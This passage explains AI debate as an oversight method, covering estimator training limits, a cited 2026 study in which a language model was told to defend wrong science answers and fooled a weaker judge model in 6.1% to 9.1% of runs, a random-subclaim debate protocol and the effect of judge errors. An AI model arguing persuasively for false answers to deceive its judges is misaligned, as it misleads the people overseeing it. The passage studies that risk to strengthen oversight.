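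Training may not find a good enough estimator. The proof constructs one by starting from uniform guesses and correcting them whenever the prover could distinguish them from the true answers. The number of corrections is limited, but each requires the true answers, so nobody can run the procedure. The estimator's size also grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of claims per round. This factor is about a billion for ten claims and $10^{27}$ for thirty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise updating the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the estimator stays close to its best response to the prover.

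Testing can't confirm the soundness result either, because the result covers every possible prover and tests can only try some of them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which uses a different protocol, told a language model to defend wrong answers to difficult science questions. A weaker model accepted the wrong answers in 6.1% of 198 runs, and in 9.1% when the first model argued more strategically. The paper notes that testing two fixed strategies doesn't show how well the best possible deceiver would do.

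Li, Xun and colleagues avoid the Stackelberg equilibrium with a simpler protocol. The first debater answers every subclaim. The second either wins by showing that the argument is too sensitive or picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each matters. If the first debater claims that 66 of 99 studies support a false conclusion, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be wrong, so a random choice among them finds a wrong one about a quarter of the time. Honesty is then each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question instead of on average.

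A false answer loses each debate with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. For $\rho=4$ and $d=5$, this is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 debates expose it with 99% probability. Approximation weakens this guarantee gradually. If the second debater picks each subclaim with at least half the correct probability, a false answer still loses each debate with probability at least 1 in 32,768.

The human judge's errors are harder to account for, because the theorem assumes every human judgment is correct. If the judge is wrong 1% of the time, an honest debater loses 1% of its debates, and a dishonest one may lose only 1.1%. Telling them apart would require knowing the judge's error rate on those particular questions to within a tenth of a percentage point.
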